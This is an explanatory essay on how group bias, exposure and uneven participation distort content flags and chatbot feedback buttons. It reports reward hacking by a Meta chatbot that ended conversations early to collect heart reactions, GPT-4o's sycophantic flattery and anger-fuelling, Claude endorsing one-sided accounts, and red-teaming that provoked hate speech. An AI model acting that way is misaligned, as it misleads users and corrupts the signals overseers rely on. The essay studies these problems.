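Everyone in Enock and colleagues' experiments had to look at comments the researchers chose. On a real platform, the number of flags also depends on who comes across a post, who gives it enough attention to form a view, and who then bothers to report it. All three can differ between political groups, so the counts can be unequal even when everyone judges posts the same way.

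A post can get more flags just because more people see it. Suppose one post attacks Democrats, another attacks Republicans equally harshly, and 1% of the people who see each post flag it. If 10,000 people see the first and 5,000 see the second, the first gets 100 flags and the second gets 50. Exposure can also hide a bias, because an attack on Democrats that circulates mainly among Republicans reaches few of the people most inclined to flag it.

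### Which posts volunteers choose to check

In 2021 Twitter, now X, piloted Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes. Members could mark any tweet as misleading, write a note explaining why, and rate one another's notes. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand used Twitter's data to compare members' politics with those of the people whose tweets they checked. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democratic members were three times as likely to check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, while Republican members were 1.5 times as likely to check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's.

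Ratings of notes also favoured the rater's own party. Democrats rated 83.1% of other Democrats' notes as helpful and 43.3% of Republicans' notes. Republicans rated 87.1% of other Republicans' notes as helpful and 25.9% of Democrats' notes. These gaps of about 40 and 61 points are far larger than the 4 to 12 points in Enock and colleagues' experiments, but the notes were not matched. A Democrat's note usually criticised a Republican's tweet, so a Republican who rated the note unhelpful may have been reacting to its author, conclusion or quality.

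Allen and colleagues also had professional fact-checkers review 57 of the tweets that members had flagged as misleading. At least one fact-checker agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of cases, or about 49 tweets. Rand suggested that the system could therefore work well, because each side would in effect police the other's content.

The sample was small, and agreement from at least one fact-checker is a lenient standard. More importantly, checking flagged tweets can't reveal misleading tweets that nobody flagged. If Democrats mostly ignore false tweets by Democrats, their flags could all be correct and still make Republicans look worse than they are.

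People who choose what to check don't always choose by party. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* counted how often professional fact-checkers examined each member of the US Congress between 2018 and 2021. The fact-checkers examined prominent politicians more often, but did not examine Republicans more often than Democrats.

### How much choice adds to biased judgement

Martel, Allen and colleagues, in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, studied flagging both when people could choose what to look at and when they could not. In a survey experiment, 2,380 Americans scrolled through the same 80 headlines. Twenty were about entertainment, and the other 60 were split evenly between true and false and between those that suited Democrats and those that suited Republicans. The researchers asked participants to flag any headline they thought was false or misleading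 and to write a short explanation.

Whether a headline was true affected flagging much more than which party it suited. The regression results imply that participants' odds of flagging a false headline were 1.26 times as high when it suited the other party as when it suited their own. Among headlines that suited the other party, the odds of flagging were 4.9 times as high for false ones as for true ones.

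Martel and colleagues then analysed 4,442 flags from Birdwatch's first months, when members could check whatever they liked. They had fact-checkers assess 461 of the flagged tweets. The flags on these tweets divided as follows:

| Tweet | Suits the other side | Suits the flagger's own side |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers rated it misleading | 67.1% | 11.8% |
| Fact-checkers rated it not misleading | 16.2% | 4.8% |

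About 83% of the flags on Birdwatch were on tweets that suited the other side, a ratio of about five to one. When survey participants all judged the same headlines, the corresponding ratio was at most about 1.26 to one. This suggests that most of the imbalance on Birdwatch came from what members saw and chose to check. The comparison is rough, because people who volunteer to check tweets may be more partisan than survey participants, and the researchers oversampled tweets with several notes.

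Most people flagged little or nothing. About 31% of survey participants flagged no headlines, and 74% of Birdwatch members never wrote a note. Martel and colleagues divided the survey participants in half by political motivation, which combined dislike of the other party, strength of views on issues, and political knowledge. The more motivated half made 10,259 flags and the less motivated half made 5,305. The more motivated half was more biased against the other party's headlines but also more accurate: 77% of its flags were on false headlines, compared with 61.5% for the less motivated half. On Birdwatch, the more politically extreme half also wrote more notes, and fact-checkers agreed with about 79% of the flags from each half.

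Martel and colleagues conclude that platforms should welcome strong partisans, since few other people will flag posts. That is a good argument if the aim is to find as many false posts as possible. It is weaker if a company wants to use the flags as a record of what its users object to, because the most biased half of the survey participants produced about two-thirds of the flags. Flags for abuse are also harder to check than flags for misinformation. Fact-checkers can often determine whether a headline is false, but there is no comparable way to decide whether an insult is bad enough to report.

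### A model in which accurate news gets the flags

*Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging* (Coscia and Rossi, 2020) simulates how biased judgement and exposure might combine. It starts from Italian Facebook data for January 2017 to June 2018. The ten most reported websites were nine major news outlets and a satirical site, yet fact-checkers found that all the reported news from the nine outlets was true.

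Their model has about 16,000 users. Each user and each news source has a political position between −1 and 1, and most are near the middle. Sources also have a truthfulness score t between 0 and 1, which is lower for sources with more extreme positions. Users mostly follow sources and make friends with positions close to their own. When a user sees a story, the model calculates how unacceptable it is to that user. Their formula simplifies to:

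unacceptability = D / (D + t), where D is the distance between the user's position and the source's

The user flags the story if its unacceptability is above one threshold and shares it with friends if its unacceptability is below a second, lower threshold. For example, a user with a position of 0.8 and a flagging threshold of 0.3 flags a completely accurate story from a neutral source, because D = 0.8 and t = 1 give an unacceptability of 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. The same user shares a mostly false story from a source at 0.8, because D = 0 makes its unacceptability zero however false it is.

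A neutral user would flag the false story, because if its truthfulness were 0.2, its unacceptability to that user would be 0.8. But neutral users rarely see such stories, because people share them mainly with like-minded friends. Accurate stories from popular, neutral sources spread widely enough to reach users at both extremes, who flag them. As a result, most flags went to neutral and truthful sources in the simulations that fitted the Facebook data best. When Coscia and Rossi let users make friends regardless of politics, the flags became more accurate.

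The model shows that this can happen, but evidence that it does is limited. Coscia and Rossi judged the model's fit by one relationship, between a website's traffic and the number of reports it received, in data that Facebook's software had already filtered. A version without political positions fitted worse, but other explanations are possible. A simulated user never flags a story from a source that shares their exact position, whereas Martel and colleagues' participants flagged false headlines that suited their own party nearly as often as those that suited the other.

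### Moderators who both choose and decide

On Reddit, volunteer moderators run each community, and one moderator can find a comment, judge it and remove it. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) examines removed comments from 1.2 million users. It estimates the political leanings of users and moderators from what they wrote and how they were connected. Moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. The research covered more than a hundred local communities, according to an interview with Huang in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024). Huang says in the interview that the bias was not limited to one side.

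Enock and colleagues suggested that professional moderators may be less biased than ordinary users, but the Reddit results suggest that moderating experience alone is not enough to reduce bias. Reddit's moderators are volunteers looking after communities they care about, though, so they are a poor guide to how paid staff behave.

If one party's supporters wrote worse comments, moderators on both sides would remove more of that party's comments. Bias in both directions, where each side's moderators remove more of the other side's comments, rules this out as the full explanation. People may also be ruder when they argue in a community that disagrees with them, and then even an impartial moderator would remove more of the visitors' comments.

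An experiment can rule this out by controlling how offensive the comments are. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes one in which researchers wrote offensive and inoffensive versions of political comments, such as a defence of gun rights with and without an insult. They also measured how strongly participants' identity was "fused" with their cause, meaning that they felt at one with it, which Enock and colleagues did not measure. Strongly fused participants removed almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with and about 16% of those they agreed with. This result concerns the stance of a comment, not the group it attacks.

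### Who takes part

The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, surveyed 2,000 US adults in August 2021, and a third said they had reported another user or a post to a social media company for offensive speech or false information. Among social media users, 65% of strong liberals and 24% of strong conservatives said they had. The gap was about as wide among people who used social media several times a day (72% to 30%), so time spent online does not explain it.

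A German study, *Bystanders and Reporters* (Quint and colleagues, 2026), found a similar skew among people who had definitely reported something. It surveyed 699 people who had sent potentially illegal content to REspect!, an organisation whose reports must get priority from platforms under European Union law. These reporters were much further to the left and much more politically active than a sample of 1,353 German adults. A small group of frequent reporters sent a disproportionate share of the reports. Only 5–11% of the people invited each month took part, so the survey may have attracted the most committed reporters.

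The largest share of these people, 39%, had reported attacks on groups they did not belong to, and only 18% had reported attacks on themselves. Their reporting may still not be politically neutral, because a left-wing reporter who isn't Muslim may see an attack on Muslims as an attack by the other political side. A researcher who recorded only the reporter's religion would miss that.

The effect of an unbalanced group of reporters is easy to calculate. Suppose that a platform carries equal numbers of matched attacks on groups A and B, and that every reporter sees all of them. Let p be the share of reporters who belong to A, with everyone else belonging to B. Members of A flag a share x of the attacks on A and x − d_A of the attacks on B, so d_A is their flagging asymmetry. Members of B flag a share y of the attacks on B and y − d_B of the attacks on A. The overall flagging rates are:

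attacks on A: p·x + (1 − p)(y − d_B)

attacks on B: p(x − d_A) + (1 − p)·y

Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess of flags on content attacking A:

excess = p·d_A − (1 − p)·d_B

The x and y terms cancel, so the result depends only on the mix of reporters and the two asymmetries. The table applies the formula to several cases. The cases that use participation rates from the survey assume equal numbers of strong liberals and strong conservatives on the platform. They also use the 11.7-point asymmetry from Enock and colleagues' abortion experiment with one target per feed, so they illustrate the formula rather than estimate what happens on any platform.

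| Case | Group A | p | d_A (points) | d_B (points) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, party experiment's asymmetries | Republicans | 0.50 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Equal groups, equal asymmetries | Liberals | 0.50 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0 |
| 65% and 24% of each group report | Liberals | 0.73 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 5.4 |
| 72% and 30% report (frequent users) | Liberals | 0.71 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 4.8 |
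| 65% and 24% report, and liberals who report do so twice as often | Liberals | 0.84 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 8.1 |

In the first case, the reporters are half Republicans and half Democrats, but the platform still gets 6.3 points more flags on abuse of Republicans. Balancing the groups cancels their biases only if the biases are equally strong. To remove the excess with these asymmetries, Republicans would have to be fewer than 4% of the reporters, which no platform could defend as a fair sample of its users.

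In the third case, both groups are equally biased, and nearly half of that bias remains because more liberals take part. The last case shows why participation rates aren't enough. The Cato Institute asked whether people had ever reported anything, so someone who reported once in ten years counts the same as someone who reports every day. In the formula, p should be group A's share of all reporting activity, which the survey does not measure.

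The same arithmetic applies when people, such as paid raters, judge items assigned to them. Assignment removes the effects of exposure and choice, but the mix of raters and the number of items each one labels still matter. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* found that a small, politically balanced crowd could match professional fact-checkers after reading only an article's headline and opening. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (2022) discusses research of this kind and infers that political balance among labellers reduces bias in training labels, but warns that this may not hold for claims from outside the West. The formula adds the condition that the two sides must be about equally biased.

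The 6.3 points in the first case may not be bias at all. The party experiment could not rule out that both parties are equally biased and that everyone considers abuse of Republicans somewhat worse. If so, a balanced group cancels the ingroup bias completely, and the remaining 6.3 points reflect a judgement that both parties share.

### When one side's posts really are worse

On real platforms, the posts differ as well as the people judging them. In the Cato Institute's survey, 35% of strong conservatives who used social media said a company had removed one of their posts or someone had reported it, compared with 20% of strong liberals. Strong liberals report more, so they may be flagging conservatives unfairly, or conservatives may break the rules more often. The Cato Institute acknowledges that its data cannot show which explanation is right.

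If a platform receives twice as many flags on posts by one party's members, those members may have written twice as many bad posts, or reporters may be twice as ready to flag what they write. A mixture of the two could also produce the same count. This is an identification problem, because more data of the same kind would not help to choose between the explanations.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, tried to separate the explanations using Community Notes. They examined 218,382 English-language notes that members proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred the party of each post's author mainly from the accounts that author followed. About 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans. These counts alone are weak evidence about accuracy, since members can propose notes on any post they dislike.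 For example, members proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 passed the next stage.

At that stage, X's algorithm selects notes that people who usually disagree rate as helpful. Of the 19,569 notes that passed, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Democrats posted more than Republicans, so the number of posts does not explain the gap.

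They then considered whether Democrats might be overrepresented among the members. If so, Democrats would propose too many notes on Republicans' posts, and raters from the other side would reject many of them, which should narrow the gap. Instead, the gap widened from a ratio of 1.5 among proposed notes to 2.3 among those that passed, because 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts passed, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts.

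This is good evidence that biased raters are not the main reason for the gap. It is weaker evidence that Republicans post misleading content 2.3 times as often, because raters can only approve notes that somebody has written. A misleading post by a Democrat will go unmarked if nobody writes a note on it, or if the only notes are poor. In the early Birdwatch data, Martel and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed less often with Republican members' flags than with Democratic members' flags. If Republicans write most of the notes on Democrats' posts and still write weaker ones, some misleading posts by Democrats will be missed. The result also concerns only misinformation, and abuse may not follow the same pattern.

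Researchers sometimes try to solve the problem by adjusting for differences in what people post. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, studied 84,068 comments on 258 YouTube videos. Comments on right-leaning videos were more likely to disappear, but the study found no evidence of political bias after accounting for other differences, including hate speech. This kind of adjustment depends on an accurate measure of hate speech. If that measure comes from people who recognise attacks on one group more readily than on another, the adjustment will hide the bias it is supposed to remove.

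A more reliable approach is to keep the content the same and swap only the name of the group, as Enock and colleagues did. Researchers have to assign the versions at random to members of both groups, rather than let them choose what they look at. If people then flag one version more often, the difference can't come from one side having written worse posts. The method measures how people judge a text, not which side behaves worse on a real platform. To find that out, researchers could assign a random sample of real posts to judges from both sides.

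An AI developer could use both methods. Suppose users flag more of a chatbot's jokes about Democrats than its jokes about Republicans. The users who flag jokes may be mostly Democrats, or the chatbot may be writing nastier jokes about Democrats. To measure raters' bias, the developer could show raters from both parties the same jokes with the party names swapped. The same raters could then judge a random sample of the jokes as the chatbot wrote them. If raters from both parties find the jokes about Democrats nastier in the random sample, and they did not generally judge the swapped jokes more harshly when Democrats were the target, the developer should change the chatbot rather than discount the flags.

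## Feedback buttons in AI products as training and monitoring signals

The buttons under an answer are the closest thing AI products have to a platform flag. Users can usually give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and some products also let them add an emoji or file a report. As with a flag, the user chooses to judge a single item, but here the item is an answer to their own request.

### Who presses the buttons

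Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 mostly popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback. The forms almost always invited complaints, but much less often praise.

Few users give feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback in the user's own messages, and much of that was as terse as "wrong". Reactions can be even rarer, and users of Meta's chatbot add a Love reaction (a heart emoji) to only about one message in a thousand. When so few people respond, a small number of keen users can supply much of the data.

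Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to have used the buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment. Demographic groups mostly gave similar kinds of feedback, although written comments varied by region. Among people who wrote comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. The respondents were early adopters, recruited partly through AI forums, so today's users may differ.

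No published study appears to have measured flagging asymmetry in these buttons, although a name swap like Enock and colleagues' could measure it. For now, researchers have to infer the likely effect of group bias from how companies use the buttons and what people report.

### How a Love reaction becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on Love reactions, chosen partly because they correlated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's messages with a Love reaction was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

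The team collected a million examples from real conversations. Each contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 if the user added a Love reaction or 0 if not. They then trained a small language model to estimate the probability p that an answer would get a Love reaction. The penalty for each example is:

−log p if the user reacted, and −log(1 − p) if not

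If the model gives an answer a 20% chance of a Love reaction, the penalty is 1.61 when the user reacted and 0.22 when the user did not. Because Love reactions are rare, the team included extra examples so that they made up 10% of the data. This multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 111 for every kind of answer, so it should not change which answers score higher.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry formula, this method needs no second answer for comparison. It also counts no reaction as a 0, whether the user liked the answer or hated it. The score therefore depends on who presses the button as well as on what people like.

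Han and colleagues also tested whether single verdicts could replace preference labels. They took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. Flags take the same form as these verdicts, so they can produce nearly as good a reward model as preference labels, and a bias in flags could also affect the reward. However, the verdicts in this test came from a curated preference dataset, which leaves open whether verdicts are as informative when users choose when to react.

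To train the chatbot, the team combined the Love score with two other rewards, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both learned from paid annotators' preference labels. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on Love varied. They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Version | Weight on Love | Love reactions per million answers | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
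|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The smaller gain is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra reactions per million answers. The chatbot changed mostly in tone, becoming more cheerful. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat.

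The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Users often add a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking, sometimes in every turn. Its behaviour had been shaped by a user habit unrelated to the quality of its answers, and a habit of favouring one's own group could shape a chatbot in the same way.

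The Love score also penalised some justified refusals, because people rarely add a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to compensate. If a user asks for a vicious attack on a rival group, the Love score may be higher for the attack than for a polite refusal, and the outcome depends on how strongly the safety reward offsets the difference.

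### Why another Meta team limited its use of the buttons

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, were more cautious. They worked on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict several user signals, including thumbs up, thumbs down, Love reactions and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They found four problems:

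- **Delayed feedback.** Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs up to the final answer, so the model favoured long answers over useful questions.
- **Ending bias.** Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differed widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict reactions by recognising the task and ignoring the quality of the answer.
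- **Dependence on earlier turns.** The model relied too much on the mood of the conversation so far and too little on the latest answer.

A reward model could learn a similar shortcut from differences between groups. If Republicans give more thumbs up than Democrats, for example, the model could raise its score whenever the conversation suggests that the user is a Republican. This would do little harm by itself, because training compares possible answers to the same user, and all of them would get the bonus. It would do harm if the model also gave higher scores to answers that match the user's politics.

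Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. They used predicted thumbs up and predicted continuation only as extra scores in rejection sampling, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the best for training. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing a model towards higher scores, so the model has many chances to exploit a flaw in them. Rejection sampling only selects among answers that existing models give, so it can still favour an answer that flatters the user's side, but it puts less pressure on the model to become more flattering.

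The team's reward model for user conversations had also misled them. It rated the twelfth version of the chatbot above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, but in a live test one of the two measures of user engagement fell by 2.9% and the other barely moved. The team then began treating win rates above 65% as a warning.

### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

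The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used memory, and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. The episode is therefore good evidence that feedback buttons can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed in this case.

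OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, but none that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge the trial, so a fault that users enjoyed could pass both stages.

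The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from early usage and other internal signals, including user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

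Neither post discusses political or other social groups. But a chatbot that fuels users' anger will probably also fuel their anger at rival groups, and they may reward it for that.

### What users flag

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, give a rare view of what people complain about. They studied red teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into bad behaviour, and also compared how members and non-members of a targeted group labelled the results. To see how the tests differed from ordinary use, they included 3,165 conversations from 2023 that users had flagged. They sorted all the conversations into 20 clusters by similarity and named each cluster by hand.

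| Topic of flagged conversation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 426 | 13.5% |
| Refusals and AI training | 347 | 11.0% |
| Politics (two clusters) | 227 | 7.2% |
| Gender and race bias, demographic hate, and racism (three clusters) | 188 | 5.9% |
| Everything else (twelve clusters) | 1,023 | 32.3% |

Only about 6% of the flagged conversations were in the clusters closest to the abuse in Enock and colleagues' experiments. The true share of complaints about abuse could be smaller or larger. The conversations were clustered by topic, not by why users flagged them, so a user whose conversation is in the racism cluster may have been annoyed by a refusal or a lecture. Complaints about abuse could also be in other clusters. The data also come from only one company's model in 2023.

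A flagging asymmetry would change the total only slightly, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation assumes that all 188 flags were about abuse, that users saw equal amounts aimed at their own group and at others, and that they flagged the two kinds at 65.4% and 53.7%, the rates in Enock and colleagues' abortion experiment with one target per feed. About 103 of the flags would then concern abuse aimed at the user's own group, and 85 would concern abuse aimed at another. The difference of about 18 flags is 0.6% of the 3,165.

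A developer who only counts complaints would hardly notice 18 flags. They could matter more to a reward model, because they would be a tenth of the flags about insulting answers that it was trained on. The thousands of complaints about software and advice would do little to correct a bias in how it scores insulting answers.

### Approval for taking the user's side

Group bias may affect feedback more through answers that nobody would call abusive. People ask chatbots about arguments with relatives, strikes, wars and elections, and their wording often reveals which side they are on. A user who gives a thumbs up because the chatbot agreed with them shows ingroup bias if they would have given a lower rating to an equally good answer for the other side.

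In an invented example, half of a chatbot's users are Democrats and half are Republicans. Of the political answers they rate, they give a thumbs up to 70% of those that favour their own party and 50% of those that favour the other. Averaged over all users, answers favouring either party get a thumbs up 60% of the time. The two biases seem to cancel, as they did for evenly matched groups of reporters on a platform.

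But a reward model takes the conversation as input along with the answer. When the conversation shows that the user is a Democrat, the model can learn to predict a 70% chance of positive feedback for the answer that agrees with Democrats and 50% for the other. The gap in log-odds is ln(70/30) − ln(50/50), or about 0.85. For a Republican, a gap of the same size favours the Republican answer. Training on this reward would teach the chatbot to side with whoever is asking, and recruiting equal numbers from each party would not prevent it. Paid raters are less likely to cause this problem, because they did not write the prompt and may well support the other party.

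Evidence from real conversations fits this account, although it doesn't concern rival groups. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed value judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. In some conversations like these, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution, or called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side.

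Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations overall, in every subject area the researchers checked. This doesn't prove that users were rewarding the chatbot for taking their side, because the ratings applied to whole conversations and there were no ratings of a more balanced answer for comparison. Users may have liked the warmth or the practical help. Claude was also judging individuals, such as a partner, rather than members of a rival party or religion.

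When someone posts an attack on Muslims on social media, Muslims may see it and flag it. That safeguard is also missing from private chats, where only the person who asked a chatbot for the attack sees the answer. Participants in Enock and colleagues' experiments often flagged abuse aimed at the other side, but they had come across it in a feed. People who request an attack are much less likely to report it. The same ingroup bias that leads the targets of abuse and their allies to object more on a platform may mean that nobody objects in a chat.

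### What reports reveal and what they miss

Developers also use feedback to monitor released models. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data about those systems throughout their lifetime, and Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help providers meet such requirements. At Meta, reports about an AI character can trigger a manual review. Han and colleagues propose using their Love score as one of several checks before a release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real users' Love reactions.

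Biased reports are less of a problem for monitoring than for training, because a single report can reveal a serious fault and staff can read the conversation and decide for themselves. The greater danger for monitoring is that one group reports less than another and its problems go unnoticed.

Poor design is one likely cause. Frik and colleagues found that feedback forms that listed problems always included answer quality, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. Some products hid those options further down or put them in a separate reporting tool. The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to report imagined problems with a prototype. Some of those with a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs buttons at first and looked for another way to report it. A flag icon beside the thumbs didn't solve this, because some people couldn't tell how it differed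 from a thumbs down. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, the most common reason for never having given feedback was not knowing it was possible.

Suppose a chatbot insults members of groups A and B 100,000 times each. Members of A report one insult in 1,000 and members of B report one in 5,000, perhaps because fewer of them know about the button. The developer receives 100 reports about A and 20 about B. If staff investigate only problems with at least 50 reports, they will fix the insults to A and miss the insults to B.

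In this example, members of A are five times as likely to report an insult. In Enock and colleagues' experiments, people were at most 1.22 times as likely to flag abuse of their own side as abuse of the other side. If reporting rates also differ fivefold between groups of chatbot users, differences in participation will distort the counts far more than biased judgement does.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started giving feedback.

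The same researchers also ran their classifier on 1.5 million Claude conversations from general use, without relying on user ratings. A developer could use this method to search for insults to group B that nobody had reported. People would still have to check whether the classifier recognised those insults, and their own group memberships could affect what they counted as an insult.

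## Do paid raters label harm to their own group differently?

Paid raters don't choose what to look at, so any difference in how groups of them label the same material comes from their judgement. Researchers have looked for such differences in labels on chatbot conversations and social media posts.

### A test on chatbot conversations

The red-teaming project by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind is probably the closest equivalent, for AI outputs, to Enock and colleagues' experiments. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, each time trying to make it break a particular safety rule. Some had instructions to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a specific group, such as Asian people or Black women. A group of 286 people, including some of the original 225, judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule.

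Two raters read each conversation and chose one of four answers, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". If their answers were at least two steps apart, a third rater read their reasons and gave another verdict. Conversations containing an attack on a group would normally have gone to raters from that group, but the researchers deliberately sent some to outsiders to see whether group membership mattered. Of all the conversations containing such attacks, 59% had only raters from the attacked group, 24% had only outsiders, and 17% had both.

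Each verdict works like a flag. The table counts "definitely" and "probably" as flags.

| Rule | Flagged by ingroup raters | Flagged by outgroup raters | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | 9 | 1.44 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 3 | 1.13 |

The odds ratio of 1.44 for hate speech is within the range of 1.17 to 1.63 found in Enock and colleagues' experiments. The difference for stereotypes was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two rules work differently, because chance could account for much of the gap between nine points and three.

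Weidinger and colleagues also report combined rates for the two rules. The ingroup rate is 45% throughout, but the outgroup rate is 30% in the text of the preprint, 39% in the main table and 38% in an appendix table. The 30% is probably a typing error. Even 39% is puzzling, because the outgroup rate is 41% for each rule, so the combined rate should also be 41%. The separate rates for the two rules are safer to use.

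Some of the nine-point difference may come from the instructions rather than from group membership. The instructions told matched raters that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it, because of their lived experience, and that they themselves were well suited to judge from that group's perspective. Reading this may make anyone look harder for harm, which could widen the difference if the outsiders did not get the same message.

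The comparison is also mostly between different people reading different conversations. More than half of the participants were white, so the outsiders who judged attacks on minorities were probably often white. If white raters are more lenient in general, some of the nine-point difference comes from that leniency.

Raters in this project disagreed a good deal, whatever their group. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Some thought a disclaimer excused a list of stereotypes, and others blamed the user for tricking the chatbot.

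The researchers matched raters by race and gender, but not by politics. In one case, a user asked the chatbot to list controversial women, and everyone it listed was conservative. The third rater decided this was a coincidence. A conservative woman might have seen it differently, but the researchers could not test for that.

### Labels on social media posts

Researchers have far more labels for social media posts than for chatbot conversations. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 136,000 labels that some 8,500 raters gave to nearly 40,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each post contained hate speech, and reported their own age, gender, race, religion and sexuality. The dataset also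 records who each post was about.

To test for ingroup bias against, say, attacks on Jewish people, the researchers took the posts that targeted Jewish people. They paired each label from a Jewish rater with each label that a non-Jewish rater gave to the same post. In some pairs the Jewish rater's label is harsher, in some it is milder, and in the rest the two agree. The researchers then calculated two measures:

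intensity = (H − M) / (H + M)

prevalence = (H + M) / N

Out of N pairs, the ingroup rater was harsher in H and milder in M. Prevalence is how often the two raters disagree. Intensity is how one-sided their disagreements are, from −1 (the ingroup rater is always milder) to +1 (always harsher). If the ingroup rater is harsher in 20 of 100 pairs and milder in 10, prevalence is 30/100, or 0.30, and intensity is (20 − 10)/30, or 0.33.

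Multiplying the two measures gives (H − M)/N, which is 0.10 in this example. If raters could only answer yes or no, this product would equal the difference between the two groups' flagging rates, here ten percentage points. Because raters can also answer "maybe", the product only approximates that difference, but it still allows a rough comparison with the flagging experiments.

Giorgi and colleagues could compare ingroup and outgroup raters for 29 groups, and found a significant difference in 16. Ingroup raters were harsher in ten of these and milder in six. Intensity was usually 0.25 or less in either direction, which the researchers call mild or moderate. At a prevalence of 0.3, however, an intensity of 0.25 means a difference of about 7.5 points, near the middle of the 4 to 12 points that Enock and colleagues found for flagging.

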